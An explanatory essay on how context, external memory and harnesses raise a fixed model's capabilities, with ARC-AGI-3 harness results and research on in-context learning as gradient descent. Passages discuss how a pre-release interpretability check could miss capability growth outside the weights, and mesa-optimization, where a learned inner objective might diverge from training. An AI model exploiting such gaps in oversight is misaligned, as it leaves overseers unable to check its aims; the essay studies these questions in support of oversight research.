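# Capability gains from context, memory and scaffolding, and whether findings about a model's weights still describe the system

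## What does it mean for a system to gain capabilities while its weights stay the same?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model turns input into output. For years developers made models more capable mainly by building bigger networks and training them more, but a good deal of recent progress has come from changes outside the weights. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers moved their effort from the weights to the text that a model receives, and then to the software around it. According to the review, many of the largest gains in reliability involve no change to the base model.

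Interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, produces findings about what parts of a model represent or do. If the model stays fixed while the system built on it becomes more capable, those findings may remain true but explain less and less of what the system does.

### An agent that learns a game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that test how quickly a player can learn something new. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can take a handful of actions, but gets no instructions and is never told the objective (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) had an agent play these games. An agent is a model that software calls repeatedly, so that it can act, see what happened and act again. That software, called the harness or scaffold, feeds the model its input,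 runs its tools and controls what it remembers.

In this case the harness writes every action and every resulting grid to a log file, and on each turn it gives the model only the path to that file. The model has to write a short program that reads the log just to see the current grid. It runs the program, looks at the result, revises, and after roughly ten such steps submits a list of moves. The harness plays the moves and calls the model again. Only files survive between turns. The log, Python scripts and plain notes together make up the system's external memory, which is the information outside the model that it can consult across steps or sessions.

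The context is everything the model can attend to when it produces its next output: the prompt, the programs it has written this turn, and their results. The log grew to as much as 24.9 megabytes while the prompt stayed the same size, so the context never held most of the history at once. If a program's output shows that a guessed rule is wrong and the model's next guess is better, the model has improved by using material in its context, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. The improvement is lost at the end of the turn unless the model writes down what it learned.

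An earlier version of the agent kept its memory as prose and repeatedly summarised it, cutting 2,416 entries to 106. Replacing a long record with a shorter one so that work can continue is called compaction, and it can go wrong. The agent guessed from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves, recorded the guess under a heading for confirmed mechanics, and treated it as fact from then on.

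One game shows how such a system can improve. Its horizontal controls are mirrored, and the direction that works on level 4 is reversed on level 5 and reversed back on level 6. Three runs, all using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, carried the level 4 direction into level 5 and got it wrong. Two of them then rewrote their Python scripts so that the direction had to be supplied each time. That change, in a line of code, preserved the lesson that the direction has to be checked on every level, and both runs found the right direction within a few actions on level 6. The other run only corrected the stored value, carried it into level 6 and failed again. The runs also differed in prompt and operating mode, so this is an illustration and not a controlled comparison.

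Other harnesses specify how the model should organize its files. The prompt in *VISTA* (2026), a harness for the same games, instructs the model to keep its lasting understanding in one file and to use another as a scratchpad.

Not every gain of this sort is learning. A harness can make a model more capable before any memory has built up, just by giving it better tools. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) separates learning from the effect of better tools by comparing a run that keeps its notes with a run of the same system whose stored state is wiped before every puzzle. With the two fairly small models tested, notes generally did not help on repeated puzzles unless the researchers gave explicit guidance on what to store, and they helped little or not at all on new puzzles. Training the smaller model's weights did help on new puzzles. *Schema* (2026), which compares the same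 base models under a bare harness and under coding harnesses with notes and code execution, is more positive about harnesses. It argues that frontier models already have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use it.

### The model and the system, written out

In symbols, the model is a function

```
y = f_W(c)
```

where c is the context, y the output and W the weights. While it computes y, the model produces a large set of temporary numbers called activations. These depend on W and on c together, so a new context brings new activations even though no weight has moved.

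The system is a loop around that function. At step t:

```
c_t     = H(m_t, o_t, earlier outputs)
y_t     = f_W(c_t)
m_(t+1) = U(m_t, o_t, y_t)
```

Here o_t is the latest observation, such as the new state of the grid, and m_t is the external memory. H is the part of the harness that assembles the context, and U is the part that saves things. The environment responds to y_t with the next observation, and the loop repeats.

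| Part | In the game | Can it change while W is fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, W | The frozen model | No |
| Activations | Numbers computed during a single call | Yes, with every input |
| Context, c_t | Prompt, code, program output | Yes, at every step |
| External memory, m_t | Scripts, notes, log | Yes, whenever something writes to it |
| Harness, H and U | Code that builds prompts, runs tools and saves files | Yes, when a developer edits it, or the agent does if it has permission |

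"The weights stay the same" describes only one row. On level 6 of the mirrored game, f_W was the same function in all three runs, but it received different contexts because the scripts differed.

Zhou and colleagues draw on research into how people use tools to explain why a better c helps so much when f_W can do no more than before. A shopping list replaces the hard job of recalling what to buy with the easier job of recognising it on paper, without enlarging anyone's memory. Similarly, a model given a stored rule only has to apply the rule, not work it out.

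### What interpretability research reads

Most of the field's tools work on activations. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from them, such as whether a statement is true. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) built probes for a web-browsing agent that often tried to use buttons and search boxes that weren't on the page. One probe used the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had produced any words, and predicted these attempts with a score of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

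A probe of this kind identifies a direction in activation space. Researchers call it a feature direction when they take it to represent a concept. They can also use the direction for steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change behaviour. In the web study, steering along one probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones.

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to break another network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers do not choose the concepts in advance; people or other models try to label what each feature responds to after training. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as detecting a pattern that occurred earlier in the text.

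Strictly speaking, very little of what people often call knowledge of a model's weights is about the weights themselves. Researchers usually run the model on a sample of inputs, record the activations and look for structure in them. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their field concentrates on activations and pays little attention to how the weights compute them. They also point out that the features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its training data. For example, autoencoders trained on chat transcripts have a good feature for refusing harmful requests, which those trained on general text tend to lack.

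The samples are also often short. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied the method to GPT-4 using inputs of 64 tokens throughout, a token being a word or part of one. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses 256 in its main experiments, because the property it studies barely changed between 32 and 512 tokens and longer inputs take more compute. But 512 tokens is about a page of text, and an agent partway through a long job may have hundreds of pages in its context.

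A few methods decompose the weights themselves. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix into a sum of very simple pieces. They train the split so that only a few pieces matter on any given input, and removing the others, even in the most damaging combination, leaves the output nearly unchanged. One of their motives is that activation-based accounts make it hard to predict how a model will behave on inputs unlike those studied. So far they have done this for a four-layer model with 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) reach a model with 8 billion weights, but their main tests on it decompose one matrix. They also point out that a matrix can be divided in many ways, and that the weights alone don't show which division matches what the model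 does. This limits the whole approach, because researchers still need activations, and therefore a sample of inputs, to choose a division.

### Three claims a finding can make

A finding about a model can be stated as three kinds of claim. A mechanism claim is that a certain component performs a certain computation. A meaning claim is that a certain direction stands for the same concept on every input. A system claim is that a description of the model explains what the whole system does. Writers and readers easily shift from one kind of claim to another, but unchanged weights support them to very different degrees.

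Fixed weights best support claims about mechanism. A weight matrix multiplies its input by the same numbers on the thousandth step as on the first, so a correct account of that operation stays correct however many notes the system accumulates. But an account based on a sample of inputs may not be correct, because networks don't use all of their parts on every input, and an unfamiliar context may use parts that the sample didn't.

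A claim about what a direction means needs more support, because it covers inputs that nobody has tried. W determines which activations a context will produce, but it doesn't guarantee that a direction that tracked truth in the sample will track it elsewhere. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a "factuality" direction that reversed for some questions partway through a conversation. Even reformatting the web agent's list of available actions as a numbered list made Aghzal and colleagues' probes substantially worse and steering much less effective.

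Findings about the weights give the least support to claims about the whole system, because its behaviour depends on H, U, m_t and the environment as well as on W. Someone who understood f_W completely and also had the files and the harness code could in principle work out the rest, but actual findings are partial and seldom cover the files. In the web study, scrambling the list of available actions should have disrupted the agent's choices, but when the agent had already used the same page element in an earlier step, it could recover the element from its record of past actions. An explanation that traced the choice to the action list would therefore have been right about some steps and wrong about others, even though the weights were the same throughout.

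### The worry, and three answers to it

This matters in practice because people hope to use interpretability to oversee AI systems. Sharkey and colleagues list ambitious uses, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and predicting how models will act in new situations. Much of the hope for the field is that people could check a system's aims even as it becomes too capable for them to judge by its behaviour alone.

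Such a check may miss growth that happens outside the weights. Suppose a developer examines a model before release and finds nothing alarming. Over the following months the system accumulates notes and scripts, and someone gives it a better harness. No weight has changed, so nothing prompts a second examination, and the first did not cover the contexts that the new memory produces. So far this is an argument about what could happen. The game-playing agents learned which way a marker moves, but nobody has shown that they acquired new aims.

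One answer is that findings about the weights still hold, because anything in the notes has to pass through the same f_W before it can affect what the system does. Another is that they hold but cover too little. Aghzal and colleagues argue that agents fail over long trajectories and across several components, while the tools examine a model at a single step. The third is that whatever moves outside the model becomes easier to read. Wu and colleagues followed their agent's learning from its files, without access to the model, and *Conversable Complexity* (2026) makes a related argument about the traces that groups of agents leave in a shared environment.

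## How much capability can be added without changing the weights?

Some of the clearest measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games in the opening example, because several groups have run the same model on it with different software around the model. The reported gains are hard to interpret without knowing how the games are scored. ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the benchmark, scores players by how few moves they need.

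### How the games are scored

For every level, ARC Prize recorded how many moves first-time human players took and used the upper median as the baseline. If four people finished a level, for example, the third-best count is the baseline. With h for the baseline and a for the AI's number of moves, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* amounts to this:

```
level score  s_l = min( (h / a)^2 , 1.15 )
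game score       = (1*s_1 + 2*s_2 + ... + n*s_n) / (1 + 2 + ... + n)
```

An unfinished level scores zero, and the total score is the average over all games. The rules also cap each game's score based on the levels finished, so a player who completes four of five levels can score at most 66.7% on that game.

Squaring penalizes extra moves heavily. A player who needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1%. Squaring also magnifies differences in efficiency. A system that finishes the same levels in 58% of the moves roughly triples its score, so a tripled score can reflect a much smaller gain in ability.

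Only moves in the game count towards the score, so a model can reason, call tools and run programs between moves without lowering it. This favours any harness that helps a model work something out before acting. The benchmark arguably should reward that, but its score leaves out much of the work.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games and uses a separate "semi-private" set of 55 to test commercial models. The public games are easier and anyone can study them, so scores on the two sets aren't comparable. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a high score on them proves.

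### Letting the model keep its reasoning

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a July 2026 test on the benchmark's public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% in a harness that OpenAI wrote. The weights were the same, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens in OpenAI's harness. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

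GPT-5.6 Sol writes out private reasoning before it acts, but the official harness deleted that reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the plans and guesses that had led to them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 40 boards, and in a long game the model could lose the moves that had revealed what the controls did.

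OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of dropping them. The model played better while producing fewer output tokens. It thought less before each move, so the improvement did not come from getting it to think more.

OpenAI was testing its own model. It reported the two changes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Its harness also set the limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. The company says this makes little difference because nearly all the text is grids, in which one character is one token.

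### The same comparison on unseen games

In September ARC Prize itself ran a similar comparison on the semi-private games with OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the visible notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations.

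| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Switching from the Standard harness to the adapter raised Astra's score by about 36 points at "max" reasoning effort and about 62 points at "none". As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes, Astra at "none" in the adapter beat Astra at "max" in the Standard harness by 34 points. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting, at roughly $17,000 to $23,500 each, against $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness. The adapter scores are too close to 100% to show how much reasoning effort still matters there, and the best, 99.9%, is not meaningfully different from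 the scores around it.

The bottom row is odd. If "none" means the model writes no private reasoning, the adapter had little reasoning to preserve, so most of the 62 points must have come from something else, perhaps from how the adapter stores and compacts the conversation. ARC Prize doesn't separate the effects of the two features or explain why "low" did worse than "none" in the Standard harness. I would not read too much into any one row, but the gap between the columns is large in all six.

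GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the standard setup. TNW argues that this should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, although many reports, including its own, used 99.9%. By TNW's comparison, the new model added 55 points and the adapter about 36 more. Other splits are possible, however, and we would need GPT-5.6 Sol's score with the adapter on the same games to know how well the old weights could already have done.

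### A log that the model can search

Retained reasoning and compaction keep more of the past in the context. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead stores it in a text file outside the context, much as in the opening example. After each move, the harness appends the move number, the level, the score, a summary of the model's plan, the move and the resulting board. It never summarises or deletes entries in the file. The model can search the file with text commands or write Python programs to analyse it. The prompt is only about 30 lines long.

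The study has a useful control, an agent with the same model and coding software but without the log. That agent also saw each new board, could run Python and could write notes freely. With up to 500 moves per game on the public set, the log raised the average score by 15.7 to 21.0 points for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 went from 24.0% to 41.2% over five runs.

Fox and colleagues then tested the system with different sets of tools. The complete log apparently helped little until GPT-5.5 could compute with it. When the model had the log but could only read files, it scored 23.1%, no better than the agent with every tool and no log. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, adding Python raised it to 38.3%, and adding tools for writing and editing files raised it to the full system's 41.2%.

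The model's own notes mattered much less. Wiping its working files after every call barely changed the score with the log (40.7%) but lowered the score without it by about four points. The gain did not depend on a large context. The agent with the log did no worse when the software compacted the context at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, although its log could run to 320,000 lines. The agent without the log got steadily worse as the limit fell.

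The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't reveal the rules. In one, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. With the log, the model wrote a simulation of the game, exhaustively searched the joint positions of the blocks, and found routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, against an average of 34.2% without the log. In games where the board shows nearly everything, the agents with and without the log both did well.

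More elaborate harnesses scored slightly higher but cost much more. WorldModeler, whose prompt of around 600 lines instructs the model to build and maintain a simulator, reached 45.1% with GPT-5.5 but used 5.8 times as many billed tokens. Billed tokens are weighted by price, since reused input is cheaper than new output. With Claude Fable 5, the harness from *Schema* reached 84.4%, compared with 82.1% for PRO-LONG, but used 4.2 times as many billed tokens.

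Those last two figures take the better of two attempts at each game, which inflates them. Taking the best of five raises GPT-5.5's score from 41.2% to 60.1%. With 2,000 moves per game instead of 500, Fable 5 scored 94.6% on single attempts, for about $1,500, and 97.4% when the researchers reran some games and kept the better result.

Fox and colleagues also tested the agent on NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. The agent played five games in a row and kept its log throughout. The log made only a modest difference in the first game. By the fifth, GPT-5.6's best score so far averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored lower but showed a similar ratio. The agent seems to have learned from earlier failures, but all five games used the same random seed, so the log may have helped partly by preserving facts about that particular dungeon.

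Two of the models tested on ARC-AGI-3 came out after the benchmark did, and their training may have included the public games. That would affect scores both with and without a log, so it casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the 18-point average gain.

The same caution applies with more force to a claim from Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building agents, adapted the PRO-LONG design to run Claude Opus 5 on the 25 public games. It compares the result with Opus 5's 30.16% and credits the difference to the harness. But the 30.16% is a score on the semi-private games, so both the games and the harness differ, and the comparison doesn't show how Opus 5 would have done on the public games without the toolkit. Strands Agents also measured the 99.95% itself, though it has published its code.

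### Instructions that a model writes for itself

All these systems treat each game as a new problem. Another way to improve a fixed model is to have it practise, write down what it learned and use those notes on later tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, built a system of this kind in which the same model plays three roles. The Generator attempts a task. The Reflector draws lessons from what happened. The Curator turns those lessons into short entries in a growing "playbook", which is added to the context for the next task.

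Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often the Generator found it helpful or harmful. Ordinary code merges new entries and removes duplicates, so the model never has to rewrite the whole playbook. The reason for avoiding full rewrites came from a test of an earlier method that used them. The notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model compressed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes.

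The main tests used DeepSeek-V3.1. On AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks in simulated everyday apps, the average score rose from 42.4% to 59.4%. On two financial tests, average accuracy rose from 69.1% to 81.9%. Filling the context with worked examples from the same training tasks raised the AppWorld score to only 46.0%, so most of the gain came from the lessons the model drew from its experience.

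The playbook can only be as good as the feedback the model gets. On AppWorld, the model could see whether its code ran, and it reached 57.2% without being given the correct answers. One financial task, labelling items in company filings, gave no such feedback. When the model updated its playbook as it went along without being told the answers, its accuracy on that task fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

A test by a different group supports the general result. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared Agentic Context Engineering with their own method in *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents*, using GPT-4.1 mini. Agentic Context Engineering raised success on simulated household tasks from 75.4% to 93.3%, and the average score on a shopping task from 45.1% to 53.6%. Their own method, which sorts lessons into four types and discards those that don't help, reached 96.3% and 61.3%, but those scores come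 from its best round, and choosing the best round after the fact inflates a method's scores.

One entry from their household tests shows the kind of thing such a system learns. After fourteen exploratory steps, the agent discovered that a sink cleans an object even with the tap off. This is a quirk of the simulator, so a model could not know it in advance, however great its general ability.

### Does the harness add a capability or release one?

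A gain of 36 points with the same weights has two possible explanations. The better harness may have given the system an ability it didn't have, or training may have already put the ability in the weights and the poorer harness stopped the model from using it.

OpenAI favours the second, at least for its own result. It says that keeping the reasoning and summarising long conversations is "how our models are trained", and also how they run in its products. On this account, the model did badly in the official harness because it had been trained to rely on its earlier reasoning, which the harness deleted after every move.

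This is plausible, and the drop in output tokens fits it. It is also convenient for OpenAI, which wants people to judge its models in its own harness. The remark doesn't settle the matter, because remembering earlier conclusions should help almost any player, whether or not it was trained that way.

ARC Prize originally had a different worry, that a harness's results could reflect the intelligence of the people who designed it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a test in which researchers built harnesses after seeing only three games. With one harness, from a team at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one unfamiliar game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that such gains reflect handcrafted strategies that don't transfer to new problems, and it left such harnesses off its official leaderboard.

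PRO-LONG, also from Duke, makes that explanation less convincing as a general one. Its prompt contains little advice about how to play, yet it helped models from different companies and came within four points of a harness with a prompt twenty times as long. It mostly adds a faithful record, and the models worked out how to use it.

But Fox and colleagues stress that searching files with code comes naturally to coding agents, whose developers train them for such work. The weights also still set much of the limit on performance. At 500 moves per game, GPT-5.5's best of five attempts (60.1%) was well below Fable 5's best of two (82.1%). The blogger Beren argued in 2024 that the core model was the bottleneck for agents and that better scaffolding could do little about it. The claim about the core model has held up better than the claim about scaffolding, which now looks wrong.

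I think the two interpretations fit different parts of the evidence. Restoring reasoning that a model has learned to depend on mostly releases capability the model already had. The household agent's fact about the sink is an addition, since it came from the simulator and was not in the weights. The maze game involves both, because the model already knew how to write a search program but the Python interpreter carried out the search.

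The line also moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique for GPT-3 and that OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. Training may build into one generation of models a capability that a harness added to the previous one, and removing that capability then looks like suppression.

### A test that could separate the two

OpenAI and ARC Prize each ran one trained model in two harnesses. To separate the explanations, someone would have to vary the training as well. Starting from the same base model, a developer could train one copy with its reasoning kept between steps and another with its reasoning deleted after every step, using the same tasks and the same amount of computing. Each copy would then play unfamiliar games in both harnesses. For each set of weights W, the quantity to measure is

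```
G(W) = score of W with reasoning kept - score of W with reasoning deleted
```

If the harness mainly brings out abilities the model learned in training, G should be large for the first copy and small for the second, which would have learned to write everything important in its visible notes. If keeping the reasoning helps regardless of how the model was trained, G should be about the same for both. The games would have to be hard enough that neither copy scores near 100%, because scores that high would hide the difference, as they may in Astra's results.

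Tools need a different test, in which a researcher could let the model write its search program but withhold the output, so that the model has to trace the program's steps itself. If the score drops sharply, the interpreter was doing computation that the network couldn't do within the same limits. PRO-LONG provides weak evidence of this, since adding Python raised the score by 11 points when the model could already search the log. But Python also makes the boards easier to read, and the experiment doesn't separate that benefit from the benefit of running a search.

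The answer matters for interpretability because the two cases have to be studied differently. A released ability is in the network, but researchers who study the model only in a bare harness may never give it the inputs that trigger that ability. They would need to record activations while the model works with its reasoning intact. The maze search ran in Python, so changing the inputs would not reveal it inside the network. Researchers would have to read the program to explain that part of the system's success.

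## What happens inside a model when it learns from its context?

The household agent's fact about the sink was in its notes, not its weights, but the weights had to contain a way of turning what the agent read into different behaviour. Training can install a learning procedure in the weights that can then learn new things from each context, though what it learns exists only in the activations.

Researchers have found learning procedures of this kind inside small networks, in some cases by matching the procedure to the network's individual weights. They still disagree about how large language models learn from context.

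### Attention, and the simplest known case

Most language models are transformers, networks that hold a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and revise it layer by layer. Information moves between tokens in the attention layers. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens in the context and adds up those tokens' values, counting a value more heavily when its key matches the query better. A layer usually has several attention heads, which do this in parallel, each with its own matrices.

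The simplest known mechanism for learning from context is the induction head, described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. It depends on two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the token after it, so that B's vector records that A came before. The second finds a token whose record matches the current token and copies that token to the output. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the two heads make "sat" more likely. The weights store the general rule of repeating what followed last time, while the specific words come from the context. Olsson and colleagues present strong causal evidence that induction heads do most of the in-context learning in small models that have only attention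 layers, but their evidence for large models is only correlational.

### How an attention layer can take a step of gradient descent

Attention can do more than copy from the context. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single attention layer can reproduce the effect of one step of gradient descent on examples in its context. Gradient descent is the usual way to train a network. Each step measures the error on some examples and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

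Their proof uses linear attention, which is simpler than ordinary attention. Ordinary attention uses an operation called softmax to convert its match scores into positive proportions that add up to one. Linear attention uses the raw scores instead.

Suppose the context contains pairs of numbers (x, y) and the network has to predict y for a new x. The simplest model to fit is y = w·x, where w is a single number. The network has to learn w from the context, and w is separate from the network's own weights, W.

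Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting value of w = 0 and a step size of 0.1. Gradient descent on half the sum of the squared errors goes like this:

```
L(w)      = 1/2 * [ (w*1 - 2)^2 + (w*2 - 4)^2 ]
gradient  = (w*1 - 2)*1 + (w*2 - 4)*2  =  -10    at w = 0
new w     = 0 - 0.1 * (-10)            =  1
```

For x = 3, the updated model predicts 3. (The original paper averages the error over the examples, so with two examples it would need a step size of 0.2 to give the same numbers.)

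Now let attention do the job. Each example is one token that holds both its x and its y. The weight matrices are set so that an example's key is its x, its value is its y, the query is the new x, and the layer multiplies the total by 0.1. The layer computes

```
0.1 * [ 2*(1*3) + 4*(2*3) ]  =  0.1 * (6 + 24)  =  3
```

The two answers agree for any set of pairs. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent gives w = 0.1 × Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new x is 0.1 × Σ yᵢxᵢx. Attention multiplies the same numbers in a different order, without calculating w.

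But then a second layer has no stored w to improve. The solution is to change the data instead. Once w = 1, the model already accounts for 1 of the 2 in the first pair and 2 of the 4 in the second. The first layer subtracts those amounts as it runs, which leaves (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the next layer performs the same operation on what remains:

```
0.1 * [ 1*(1*3) + 2*(2*3) ]  =  0.1 * (3 + 12)  =  1.5
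```

Adding this to the earlier 3 gives 4.5, the same prediction gradient descent makes after its second step, when w = 1.5. The true rule is y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. Each extra layer halves the remaining error in this example, so a third layer would give 5.25.

If the context contained (1, 5) and (2, 10) instead, the first layer would output 7.5, which corresponds to w = 2.5, with no change to the network's weights. Someone who inspected the layer's weights could find the step size and the way the layer combines examples, but not the values 1 or 2.5.

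A construction like this proves only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on a stream of new random regression problems, with ten examples each. The trained layers made almost the same predictions as one well-tuned step of gradient descent. After a simple rescaling, their weights matched the hand-built ones so closely that averaging the two sets gave a network that performed equally well. The trained layers also failed where gradient descent did, on inputs much larger than those in training. This evidence is unusually direct because the comparison covers the weights as well as the outputs.

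Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step so that later steps make faster progress. With five different layers, averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer worked. Restoring softmax made the match worse, but it was still recognisable.

Putting x and y in the same token is also artificial, because a question and its answer are normally separate tokens in text. When the researchers separated x and y, a two-layer network learned to merge neighbouring tokens in its first layer and take one gradient step in its second. The merging is much like the first half of an induction head.

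### Optimizers in networks trained to predict what comes next

Those networks were trained on regression problems, so their training directly rewarded a learning procedure. Language models are instead trained to predict the next token. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) moved closer to that setting in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* by training transformers to predict the next vector in a sequence.

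A simulated system generated each sequence by repeatedly multiplying its current state by a matrix and adding a little noise. Every sequence had a new matrix, so the network had to estimate it from what it had seen of that sequence rather than memorise it. In harder versions, the network saw only part of the state, or the state changed nonlinearly.

The researchers then used probes to test for the steps their theory predicted. A network that learns from "before and after" pairs first has to build those pairs, so the first layer should add the previous item to the current token's vector. A probe recovered the previous item from that layer almost perfectly. When the network was given only part of the state, the theory predicted a longer record, and the probe could recover several earlier items. The researchers also probed each layer for the next item, which the network had to predict. These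 probes were more accurate in deeper layers and with longer contexts, as expected if each layer moved the prediction closer to its target.

The evidence for this is more direct in simplified networks than in complete transformers. In a single linear attention layer, the trained weights implemented one gradient step almost exactly. For deep linear networks, a formula with 16 numbers per attention head instead of 3,200 described the trained model with almost no loss. In complete transformers, errors fell with context length almost exactly as the theoretical optimizer's did, even though the researchers had tuned the optimizer for its own performance and not to imitate the network. But different algorithms can produce the same error curve, and a probe can find information that the network doesn't use.

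Another test counts against pattern-copying as the explanation, at least on these tasks. An induction head finds the single best match in the context, which depends on softmax's sharp selection. When the researchers replaced any one softmax layer after the first with a linear layer trained to imitate it, performance hardly changed, provided the vectors had enough dimensions.

The procedure also explains a mistake the networks made. When the researchers gave the trained networks ordinary regression examples, which were not in their training data, the error rose briefly before it fell. The first layer was pairing every token with its neighbour, including each answer with the next, unrelated question. Large language models show a similar early rise in error, and this kind of pairing may be one of the causes.

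### Mesa-optimization

von Oswald and colleagues call the learner inside the network a mesa-optimizer, a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019. The training process is the base optimizer, which adjusts W to score well on an objective that the developer chose. If the resulting network itself runs an optimization process, with an objective of its own, that process is mesa-optimization.

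Alignment researchers care about this because developers choose the first objective but not the second. The two might lead to the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere, and making them agree is known as inner alignment. Olsson and colleagues point out that in-context learning already makes it harder to anticipate what a model will do after a long input. They add that it would be an obvious way for hidden optimization to happen after training, whether or not this happens today.

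The transformers in these experiments are a mild case. Their inner objective is to reduce the squared error of predictions about the current sequence, which is nearly the same as their training objective. It concerns only a list of vectors, not the outside world. The researchers describe their result as a toy model. It shows that training can produce an optimizer inside a network without anyone designing one, but it provides no example of an inner objective that has diverged from the training objective.

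### Where the gradient-descent account fails

Even in toy models, training doesn't always produce a model that performs gradient descent. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed a single linear attention layer that learns to predict sequences in which each vector is a fixed matrix times the one before. They proved that, from a suitably structured starting point, the layer learns to perform exactly one step of gradient descent if the first vector of each sequence comes from a suitable distribution, such as one whose coordinates are independent and average zero.

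They also proved that the resulting learner can be poor. If the first vectors come from a normal distribution, the prediction is on average only a fifth of the true value, however long the context. The reason is that the step size is part of W and has to serve every sequence. In their setup, a coordinate keeps the same magnitude throughout a sequence, and with a long context the prediction for it works out as

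```
prediction / true value  =  x^2 / (5 * s^2)
```

where x is the coordinate's starting value and s² is the variance of the distribution. The average of x² is s², hence the fifth. The ideal step size would be different for every coordinate of every sequence, and a single layer has only one to offer. If all the nonzero coordinates have the same magnitude, one step size suits them all and the layer predicts perfectly.

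The outcome changes again when every sequence starts from the same vector of ones. Zheng and colleagues proved that training then does not, in general, arrive at plain gradient descent, and their simulations suggest that it arrives at a modified version that rescales the inputs. So even for the simplest architecture, we can't infer a network's learning rule just from knowing that it is a transformer trained on prediction, because the rule also depends on the training data.

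A more common complaint is that all of this evidence comes from small networks and synthetic tasks. Dai and colleagues tried to close the gap in 2023 with the bolder claim that a real language model responds to examples in its context much as if someone had fine-tuned it on them (trained its weights a little further). Deutch, Magar and colleagues repeated the comparison on a model with 1.3 billion weights in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023). They measured how a set of examples changed the output of each attention layer, first when the examples were in the context and then when the model was fine-tuned on them. A score of 1 means the two changes point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

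The trained model's similarity scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.17 across five datasets. A network with random weights, which cannot learn from context, scored between 0.04 and 0.18 and matched or beat the trained model on four of the five. Because this similarity appears without any learning, it can't be evidence about how learning works. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention patterns, the trained model scored higher than the random network on three datasets, so the random network doesn't reproduce all of the similarity.

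Deutch and colleagues also object that fine-tuning adjusts early layers using error signals from later ones, whereas when a model reads its context, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. A version of gradient descent that follows this order raised the average score for attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

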